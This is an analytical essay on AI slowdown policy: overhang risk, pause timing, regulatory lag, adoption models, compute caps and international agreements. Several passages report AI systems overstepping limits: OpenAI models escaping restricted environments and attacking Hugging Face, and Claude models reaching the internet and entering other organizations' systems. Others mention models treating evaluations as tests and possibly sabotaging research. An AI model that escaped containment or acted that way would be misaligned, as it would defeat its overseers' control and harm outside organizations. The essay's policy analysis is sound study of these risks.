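| Limit on the monthly danger | −10.5 points | +24.5 points |
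| Using only older models for AI research | −6.8 points | +12.1 points |

The two best rules move a lot of compute into safety research early. The last rule, which resembles a very long version of Amodei's waiting period, works badly because it slows development most near the end, when capabilities are rising fastest and each extra month is most dangerous. A short waiting period would do less harm, but it might also gain time at the wrong stage.

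In one result that seems to contradict all this, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so when development resumes, the lab gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have otherwise. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative risk, and the faster finish removes 0.201. If the pause begins after about month 13, waiting adds more risk than the faster finish removes.

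So the pause helps only because of the rapid catch-up that people who worry about an overhang want to avoid. Gan assumes that catching up quickly doesn't make each step more dangerous. In this scenario, advancing accounts for half the total risk. The benefit of the pause would disappear if catching up made each step about 25 percent more dangerous. If the danger per month rose with the square of speed, each step would be about 40 percent more dangerous and the pause would increase the risk.

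Someone who thinks safety research is nearly useless could still use this result to argue for an early pause, but only if they deny that jumps are especially dangerous. The overhang argument for speed depends on the assumption that they are.

### Is it better to pause early or late?

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing recommends reaching AGI quickly and then, if necessary, waiting before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This resembles Altman's 2023 position.

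Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the actual system to study. Safety progress would be very fast for a few weeks or months and fairly fast for about a year after that. It would then return to roughly its earlier pace for several years and eventually become very slow. The best pause in his model is often a few months or years long. In some cases, it is worth speeding up AI development beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

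His simplest model, which leaves out the windfall, shows what drives the answer. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would have probability p of killing everyone, and that safety work reduces this risk at a continuous rate r. People now die at a rate of one in 40 a year, and a successful launch would cut that to one in 1,400. The wait that gives people alive today the longest expected lives is

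best wait = (1/r) × ln[p × (1/40 + r) ÷ (1/40 − 1/1,400)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For a starting risk of 50 percent:

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1 percent |

Waiting isn't worthwhile when safety work is very slow, and needn't last long when it is very fast. The longest waits come in between.

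In the second row, a 19 percent chance of killing everyone is acceptable under Bostrom's formula because 2.5 percent of people die during each year of waiting. Bostrom acknowledges the ethical limits of counting only people who already exist. He leaves future generations for later work and doesn't claim to support any particular policy.

For someone who cares only about preventing extinction, the only downside of waiting is exposure to other threats to humanity. If those threats add up to a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait in the second row rises from about nine years to about 38. Bostrom's short pauses therefore don't show that moving quickly makes a catastrophe less likely.

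The idea of a safety windfall doesn't depend on his ethics. If it's right, a month with the finished system is worth more for safety than a month beforehand. That alone doesn't justify hurrying through the earlier stage, since safety research makes progress then too. Anyone who can take as long as they like should go slowly at both stages. Hurrying early makes sense only if something limits the total time, such as people dying or a rival catching up.

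Gan tests when a later pause is better than an earlier one. In each pause in the table, the lab moves its compute from capabilities to safety for 12 months, then continues along its original path without racing to catch up.

| How safety research changes over the 18 months | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to begin | Fall in risk if the pause begins at once | Fall in risk if it begins in the best month |
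|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Becomes three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Equally productive throughout | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Becomes three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting to pause brings a real benefit only in the last row, where stronger models make research more productive and much of what people learned from weaker ones no longer applies. In that row, pausing immediately gains about 45 points over not pausing, and choosing the best month adds only about three more. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best month to pause in that row is the 26th, and the advantage over pausing immediately grows to about six points.

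This is compatible with Amodei's claim about 2023, because Gan's scenario begins when AI can already automate software engineering. Even the earliest pause in it gives researchers very capable models to study, so that pause may be closer to Bostrom's harbor than to the open sea.

Gan and Bostrom differ most importantly on how dangerous it is to keep a powerful system while studying it. Bostrom allows that the world may become more dangerous at that stage, but in his main model any AI catastrophe happens at launch. In Gan's main scenario, pausing for a month at month 17 adds about three times as much risk as the learning removes. A late pause may let researchers study the system they can learn most from, but it works only if developers can still contain that system. In 2026, OpenAI's models twice got out of restricted environments during testing and training.

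## Can laws and institutions keep up with faster progress?

The other main argument against faster progress is that it leaves laws and institutions further behind. Even once researchers know how to contain a powerful model, someone has to make every developer do it. That requires legislatures to hold hearings, regulators to hire staff and outside testers to negotiate for access, and most of this takes about as long as it did when AI was weaker.

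A law that takes a year to pass applies to AI that is a year ahead of the systems its drafters considered. If AI development doubles in speed, that year brings as much progress as two years did before.

### How long recent rules took

| Rule | Proposed or ordered | Ready or in effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 4 months |
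| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | About a year |
| US framework for previewing new models | June 2026 | August 2026 | About 2 months |

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-3. Negotiators wrote most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Act entered into force in 2024 (CGTN, 2026), but those rules didn't apply until August 2, 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5.

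SB 53 was much quicker, though it had a head start from a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents to the state. In the year between the bill's introduction and its taking effect, OpenAI released o3, then GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

These intervals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a new version number can mean a small improvement. A law can also avoid going out of date by leaving the details to others, as SB 53 does by holding companies to plans they write themselves. But SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models didn't exceed that limit, so they appear to fall outside the definition, although the law probably still covers the company because of its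 largest models. Within a year of the threshold taking effect, developers had largely outgrown it by getting more out of the same compute.

The rules in the table that took less time are also weaker. The European rules are binding and took over four years. SB 53 is binding but mostly requires disclosure, and the American framework is voluntary.

### Thirty days before release

President Trump scrapped a Biden-era order on AI oversight on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed his own order, asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

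On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

A government can act within days if it already has the legal power, which is a good argument for giving regulators emergency powers before they need them. It's less clear that developers could learn from how the government used its powers here. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalized the testing framework in August without publishing it. According to Conner, outsiders still didn't know in October which models it covered.

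Thirty days may also be too short, and faster progress makes the limit tighter. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 29 days after GPT-5.1, so a 30-day review of GPT-5.1 that began on its release day would have ended after its successor came out. Reviewing a model before release avoids this but delays the launch, which gives companies a reason to want less testing.

Testing organizations also have limited staff. A team that spends two months on each model can test six a year. If developers produce 12, the team has to spend one month on each or leave half untested. Hiring more people helps, but new staff need training, and the work per model is probably growing. Models now often treat their situation as a possible test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

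### What the White House Accord asks for

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, goes further than the June order because it covers training as well as release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks or enters computer systems in unintended ways.
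- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above.

None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. He also planned to appoint someone to oversee the accord, and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over "the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. Amodei, who signed the accord, said that day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

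The accord could still do some good, since an external auditor working inside a company during training might catch what a 30-day review before release would miss. But the companies choose how seriously to take it, and a company that drops a safeguard to keep up with a rival breaks no law. The accord also doesn't deal with speed. Two weeks before the signing, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of the lab heads calling for a slower pace had said which upcoming model they would delay.

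### Learning before adopting

If society is slow to find out what a technology does, one response is to adopt it more slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how slow adoption should be. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back.

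Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each quiet year is mildly good news. In the paper's main example, the initial probability is 20 percent, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t years without one,

chance that a disaster is still coming = 0.2e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

This falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is therefore to let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and add the others as confidence grows.

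The surprising result concerns how fast the new technology itself grows. The table, calculated from the paper's formula, compares two growth rates for the new technology, with the old one growing by 2 percent a year.

| Share of sectors that should have adopted | New technology grows 2.6 percent a year | New technology grows 3.8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 years | 3 percent | 5 percent |
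| After 30 years | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| After 40 years | 78 percent | 30 percent |
| After 50 years | 100 percent | 58 percent |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, except in the early years. One reason is that they assume a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable. The other is that faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few years gives up relatively little of it.

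In the model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that vary by sector can correct this. If such taxes are impractical, temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors still helps.

The result is fragile because it holds only if a disaster in a sector would cost more than the technology produces there. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner. The formula also works only if the new technology grows more slowly than people discount the future, at 4 percent a year in the example, so it can't describe the explosive growth that many people in this debate expect. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and urge caution about its conclusions.

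The most disputed assumption is that society learns about a technology's harms at the same rate no matter how few people use it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite case, in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

Take an invented example with two periods. Using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 30 percent chance that it also does 4 units of damage per period. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Using AI everywhere at once reveals whether it is harmful, at an expected cost of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. If society can then abandon a harmful technology,

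value of adopting = −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.43

Adopting is worthwhile even though the first period loses money on average, because it shows whether to continue. If society can't turn back, it bears the expected loss in both periods:

value of adopting = −0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.38

Gans's model is an economic version of the early-warning argument, and it shows how much that argument depends on being able to undo mistakes. A school that regrets buying a chatbot can probably stop using it, but nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded copies, or reverse a catastrophe that kills everyone.

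### A speed limit that moves

People learn about a technology by using it and also by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear no matter what anyone does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. In the model, a firm decides how far to develop or deploy a technology, and a regulator wants to keep the firm from going too far before anyone knows whether the technology is good or bad.

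Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can advance in each period and changes as evidence comes in. For example, on an invented scale, a regulator might let a developer go from level 4 to level 5 this year. If level 5 looks safe, the cap could rise to 7 next year, but if tests find serious problems, it could stay at 5.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best such limit gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately knows and however much it favors risk. If there are finitely many levels of technology, it is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator never has a reason to replace partway through.

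The proof of the first result assumes that the firm gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it is always at least as willing to take risks. If the firm still stays below the limit, it must have a reason, such as bad news or the value of waiting for more information. A more cautious society would want it to hold back too. The regulator therefore only has to stop the firm from going too fast and doesn't need to know why it sometimes goes slowly.

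In the model, a bad technology can also become good over time as people write laws or develop protections. This happens no faster, and perhaps more slowly, at higher levels of technology. Slowing down then has a second benefit, because it leaves more time for these safeguards, and an adaptive limit is still the best rule.

This is a good argument for adjusting limits to evidence, and SB 53's compute threshold shows the problem with fixing them in a statute. But the model has only one firm and no foreign rival. It also assumes that the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and enforce the cap, which the US government couldn't reliably do in 2026 for models inside laboratories. Without new information, a regulator has no basis for adjusting the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.

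### Do governments act only on what they can see?

Supporters of faster progress can reply that governments wouldn't use the extra time from a delay, because politicians respond to problems only once voters have noticed them. If so, slower progress would postpone the response along with the danger.

There is a lot of truth in this. Biden's order came seven months after GPT-4. The Trump administration scrapped it, but then issued its own order, which focused largely on cybersecurity and asked companies for previews of new models. The White House Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Trump seems very unlikely to have signed anything similar if AI progress had stopped at GPT-4.

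However, governments don't always wait for a visible shock before acting. The European Commission proposed the AI Act before most people had heard of large language models. Acting after a shock also helps only if there is still time before something worse happens, and faster progress leaves less time.

The visible progress of 2023 to 2026 also didn't lead steadily to stronger rules in the United States. Biden's order required companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump's order came more than two years later, after AI had advanced much further, but it made sharing models voluntary. Elections and fear of China can affect the rules more than AI's capabilities do.

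### Does AI spread slowly enough anyway?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more fundamental reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from its spread through the economy, which depends on people changing how they work. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Hospitals and power companies are likely to adopt AI more slowly still, since mistakes there can do serious harm. If AI spreads that slowly, institutions have time to adapt even when capabilities grow quickly.

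This is a strong argument for harms that need wide adoption, such as mass unemployment. But AI adoption has been faster than personal computer adoption was, according to research cited in *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026). The paper's model shows why that could matter by comparing scenarios that differ only in how fast AI automates the same eventual amount of work.

Displaced workers in the model go through a retraining system that can handle a limited number of people a year. About 8 percent of them leave the labor force for good if adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, compared with 26 percent if it takes 4.4 years. At its peak, the faster path displaces nearly 9 percent of the workforce a year, more than three times what the retraining system can handle, so people wait longer and more of them give up.

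These figures come from scenarios in which Levy Yeyati holds retraining capacity fixed, although governments can expand it. He finds that the faster path is still worthwhile if AI raises labor productivity by more than 7.2 percent from its initial level. Unemployment on this scale would be serious, but it would not be the kind of catastrophe that either side of this debate means when asking whether speed is safe.

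Slow diffusion offers much less protection against harms that start inside a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not depend on any hospital or bank adopting them. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. The 30-day review wouldn't have caught these incidents unless the companies had already submitted the models. SB 53 does cover laboratories to some extent, since it requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

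Acemoglu and Lensman's advice has the same gap. In their model, the technology does damage in the sectors that use it, so keeping AI out of schools and power plants reduces the danger. Those restrictions would not address the risk of an agent breaking out during training. A limit would have to apply to development to do that, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's can.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that the July attack did little lasting damage, but that was because the agents' goal was trivial, not because of slow diffusion. They could also fairly point out that companies and governments can use AI to strengthen their defenses.

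## When does a slowdown backfire, and can it be designed not to?

To prevent accidents like those of July 2026, a rule would have to limit what companies do inside their laboratories. But a badly designed limit could be more dangerous than no limit. Some of the clearest warnings about this come from people who want AI to slow down.

### How a slowdown can raise the risk

A slowdown can shift AI development to less careful people. Belrose argued that a pause would hold back alignment research and drive capability research underground and into countries with looser rules. This objection is serious for a rule that covers only a few companies, but weaker for one that covers the whole United States. Frontier training needs enormous data centers that nobody can quickly hide or move, and Chinese developers would have fewer American advances to copy.

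In *We’re Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes a half-hearted pause that he would consider a bad thing. A president imposes it by executive order, enforcement is spotty, and the next party in power will probably overturn it. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so developers can use all those improvements at once when it ends.

Karnofsky would still welcome a moratorium that left out chips and algorithms and began with weak enforcement, if it sent other countries a strong signal about the danger. He would then expect enforcement to improve. He has little confidence in either judgment, but together they suggest that an incomplete pause can be worthwhile if it is likely to last.

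Enforcement can also put too much power in a few hands. Joe Carlsmith counts this among his main worries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, though ordinary regulation within one country worries him much less. A domestic regulator could approve AI models without controlling them, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building them. Countries that distrust each other have no such neutral regulator. They might have to merge their AI projects, or one country might use military superiority to impose the rules on the others.

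Bostrom has similarly warned that the apparatus to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, makes the same point about compute, since whoever controlled the world's supply would hold great power. One critic of Bostrom's warning replied that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and that large data centers are no harder to control. That's a fair reply about data centers, but people can work on better algorithms almost anywhere, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be sure nobody was doing so would be much scarier than inspecting chips.

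Unfortunately, ignoring algorithms causes a different problem. As methods become more efficient, any chips that escape the limit become more useful. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer pauses, and a secret project has a fraction s of its compute, then

time to catch up = 8 months × log₂(1/s)

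With a tenth of the leader's compute, the secret project catches up in a little over two years, and with a hundredth, in about four and a half. Estimates of how long the required compute takes to halve range from five to 14 months, so a project with a tenth of the compute might need from 17 months to almost four years.

The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old pace. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow that improvement because researchers would have less compute for experiments, although automated research could speed it up. He thinks a large group of countries could probably keep limits on compute effective for at least a few years, but he doubts they could do so for decades.

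A pause might also last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises the concern that society might impose a ban and never lift it. Carlsmith criticizes people who would pause AI until someone formally proves it safe. The risk from other threats to humanity adds up during a pause, so the right time to resume depends on how quickly the danger from AI is still falling.

### Why build the brakes?

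Despite all this, Carlsmith wants companies and governments to be able to slow AI down. He thinks safe development depends on learning how to make AI safe, judging how dangerous the next step is, and holding back when it is too dangerous. Some people accept that humanity might need extra time in a realistic scenario but oppose any serious way of getting it. Carlsmith describes their position as "our plan is to die" in that scenario.

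His case for having the option to slow down is stronger than his case for any particular pause. Inspectors, chip records and legal powers take time to put in place. A government that waits for conclusive evidence of danger before starting may have no way to respond.

Carlsmith also thinks that a few years of delay would be fairly easy to justify if everyone complied. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence ended both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower end applies to someone who cares only about humanity's survival. Bostrom's calculation uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which Carlsmith considers much too high.

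Rivals may also find it easier to cooperate than people assume. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it rushes ahead alone and a 10 percent chance if both sides hold back. A country that expects its rival to wait has a strong reason to wait too.

### Five kinds of limit

The design of a slowdown determines how much unused compute builds up and how hard it is to catch cheats.

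| Limit | Does it build up an overhang? | What auditors have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause on improving frontier models | Yes, a large one if chip production continues | That nobody is training or developing stronger models |
| Cap on the share of compute used for research | Yes, but some research continues | How each company divides its compute |
| Halt to compute growth | Little unused compute, though better algorithms can pile up | Chip factories and the location of existing chips |
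| Waiting period before new models can help with AI research | A small one, since training continues | Which models help with which research |
| Limit tied to evidence of safety | Only if it holds developers back for long | Whether the evidence and the risk estimates are sound |

The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a full pause by making AI companies use all their compute to serve customers. The companies would keep earning money, and auditors would have a simple rule to check. One loophole is that an outside company could use the models to generate training data and sell it back, so developers would have to agree not to buy such data or train on their customers' records. The group sees this pause as a stopgap until there are rules that let training resume, and it would reserve some compute for safety research if possible.

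A cap lets some research continue. In the group's example, companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would be paying for discoveries its competitors could copy. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the rule seemed to work.

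*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut in the compute used for research and training would make takeoff about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. A company would make a cut of that size if it reduced this use from 50 percent of its compute to 5 percent.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers slowdown measures that regulators can adjust, because nobody knows exactly when extra time will be most valuable. The proposal combines a cap on total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on single training runs in case somebody evades the cap.

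Limits based on safety evidence should, in principle, slow development only when it is dangerous. An early design, *Coordinated Pausing*, begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops some of its work and other developers stop related work. They resume only when they meet safety thresholds.

The AI Futures Project's version sets a risk limit, and independent assessors with employee-level access estimate whether each company will stay below it. In the group's example, the limit averages roughly a 1 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover per company per month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

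The group considers this the best design if implemented well, because it rewards companies for using safer methods. But it relies on judgments that companies would try to influence and that a government could use to punish a company it disliked. By December 2026, Lifland was arguing that this design was the wrong approach for now and that caps on research compute were more promising. Amodei favors blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

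### Stopping compute growth in 2027 or 2029

If compute stops growing altogether, there are no new chips to sit idle. The time gained depends heavily on when growth stops, as shown in the table of results from the AI Futures Model, the group's forecasting model. In the model, automated coding means the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI.

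| When compute stops growing | Automated coding arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't stop | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

A stop in 2027 delays automated coding by about nine years, while a stop in 2029 delays it by only about one, because companies keep the chips they have and lose only later growth. If research compute would otherwise triple every year, companies that stopped in 2027 would have a 27th of the compute they would have had at the start of 2030, while companies that stopped in 2029 would have a third.

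Research wouldn't slow by the same factor. The forecasters assume that ten times as much compute for experiments increases research effort about 2.5-fold, and companies could still hire more people. By their rough calculation, about 70 percent of the growth in research effort comes from compute. A halt in compute growth would therefore cut the growth in research effort to about 30 percent of its normal rate, and the effect on algorithms would build up gradually.

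The later stop is more useful than a one-year delay alone would be, because it also makes the takeoff three times as long. This gives researchers more time to study very capable models.

All these dates are uncertain. They are based on the assumptions of one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. His team's median forecasts for automated coding range from 2027 to 2030. If the earliest forecast is right, stopping at the start of 2027 would be too late to delay automated coding by many years. The model also leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip research, so it may understate how much a halt would slow the takeoff.

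*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. But the model rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, which could happen without new chips.

### Is a two-week wait worth having?

Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit how companies use their newest models without restricting compute. It would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make it much longer. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing AI research to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

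A rule like this delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. It also means the public probably gets each model before the company can use it to build the next one. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research have little reason to object, because if they're right, the rule will hardly slow anything down.

The time gained is modest, though. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks, and that Anthropic's six-week delay to a pretraining run gains only two or three days.

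Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait far too short. If Anthropic lost control of its AI after six more generations of models, the waits would have gained it only 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. He also objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer period unless its competitors do, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic's safety standards more broadly as "woefully inadequate".

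Häggström is right that two weeks is far too short to solve any serious safety problem. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment, and that is the best argument for it, because it is better to discover loopholes in a two-week trial than in an emergency. For example, Anthropic has promised not to use a new model during the wait for research "aimed at" improving future models, but somebody has to decide whether fixing a bug or building a safety test counts.

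The AI Futures Project also wants trials of larger limits, including a rule that companies spend 5 to 20 percent of their compute on safety. It argues that starting early gives people practice and makes later limits easier to adopt. A government that plans to wait until coding is automated might change its mind, or might still be debating whether that had happened when AI became more dangerous. But a trial is useful only if people learn from it and then adopt larger limits. Häggström will have been right if Anthropic still has a 14-day wait when its models can do all its research.

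### Good rules at home and bad ones abroad

A rule can make one country's AI safer and still raise the risk for the world. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a cap on monthly risk lowers the leading country's own chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and a rule that AI research must use older models lowers it to 68 percent. But if a rival keeps racing, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the cap and 87 percent under the older-model rule.

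Both rules slow the leader most near the end of takeoff, which lets a less careful rival catch up when AI is most dangerous. From the beginning, limiting capability research to 5 percent of compute and spending 25 percent on safety lowers the global chance to 41 percent. These figures depend on the rival learning about safety half as fast as the leader and never choosing to slow down. They are still a good reason for a country acting alone to slow down early and put the freed compute into safety research.

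The rival might also follow the leader's example. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China either way, because its progress relies heavily on American work.

### Why agreements get harder to keep

An agreement could stop a rival from racing, but Gan argues that it would become harder to enforce as unused compute built up. Suppose two countries pause, and the one that is six months behind secretly develops AI. If it started when the pause began, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it started a year in, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, even though the visible gap between the countries hadn't changed. The other country would have less and less time to discover the cheating and respond.

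Gan works out when monitoring would become too expensive. In the example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it gets away with cheating, and 1.0 if both race. Let w be the number of months it needs to win by cheating, and m the rate per month at which inspectors would detect it. Deterring it requires

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring at a rate of m per month costs each country 27m, and each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056 a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if w is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to prevent cheating costs each country more than it gains from cooperating.

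| Change to the example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | Month 10.9 |

The payoffs are invented, so these dates aren't forecasts. With the much higher risks from Gan's takeoff scenario, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader's threat to restart its program isn't credible, because a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat.

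The effect of growing compute depends less on these choices. In the model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because its compute grows. An agreement that also stopped compute growth would avoid this problem, although secret improvements in algorithms could cause a similar one.

### Planning for the end of a pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026, includes a plan in case an agreement fails. In its main proposal, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI under joint rules. They pause in 2035, when AI systems are at about the level of top human experts, use those systems to work on alignment, and continue to superintelligence in 2040.

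Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario, explains why the plan doesn't allow fifty years for a slowdown. Treaties tend not to last. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Training also needs less and less computing power, so eventually a few hidden computers might be enough to build a dangerous AI.

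Plan A also estimates that inspectors would find only about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By Carlsmith's formula, a project with 1.5 percent of the leader's compute would match a frozen frontier in about four years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since matching the frontier might not give a decisive advantage and Plan A also includes measures to slow progress in algorithms. Still, if algorithms improved as quickly as Carlsmith's formula assumes, a five-year pause would be risky.

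If the agreement collapses, Plan A calls for destroying all the compute added since it began. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could install kill switches that its rival controls, or build its new data centers where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, and China might build in Canada. Verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

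This would greatly reduce the compute available for a sudden race, but nobody can destroy what researchers have learned. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests, and that making data centers easy to destroy wouldn't necessarily make the agreement stable. In a crisis, each country might want to strike before it lost its own data centers.

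Inspectors would also have to judge when it was safe to continue, which Carlsmith considers one of the hardest parts of an international agreement. To show that its next model is safe, the leading country may have to reveal its best algorithms to a rival's inspectors, who could pass them to a secret project. Plan A deals with this by making AI research public.

A commenter on *AI 2040* objected that open publication is how the field has advanced so quickly, and wanted to restrict the spread of new ideas instead. Another replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient method, either could use it secretly. Publication makes such a secret advantage less likely, but it also helps anyone with hidden chips.

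Some people want much more time than Plan A provides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can develop it safely. A commenter who had worked on *AI 2040* suggested that severe limits on compute supply might gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving. Such limits would leave less unused compute than Plan A, which allows much new computing capacity.

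Carlsmith would keep limits in place at every new level of capability and let developers advance whenever they met the safety standard for the next one. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine one long pause followed by unrestricted development. Plan A would similarly have both countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate before its 2035 pause. Raising limits gradually would keep developers from using years of accumulated compute and research all at once, but only while governments kept enforcing the limits.
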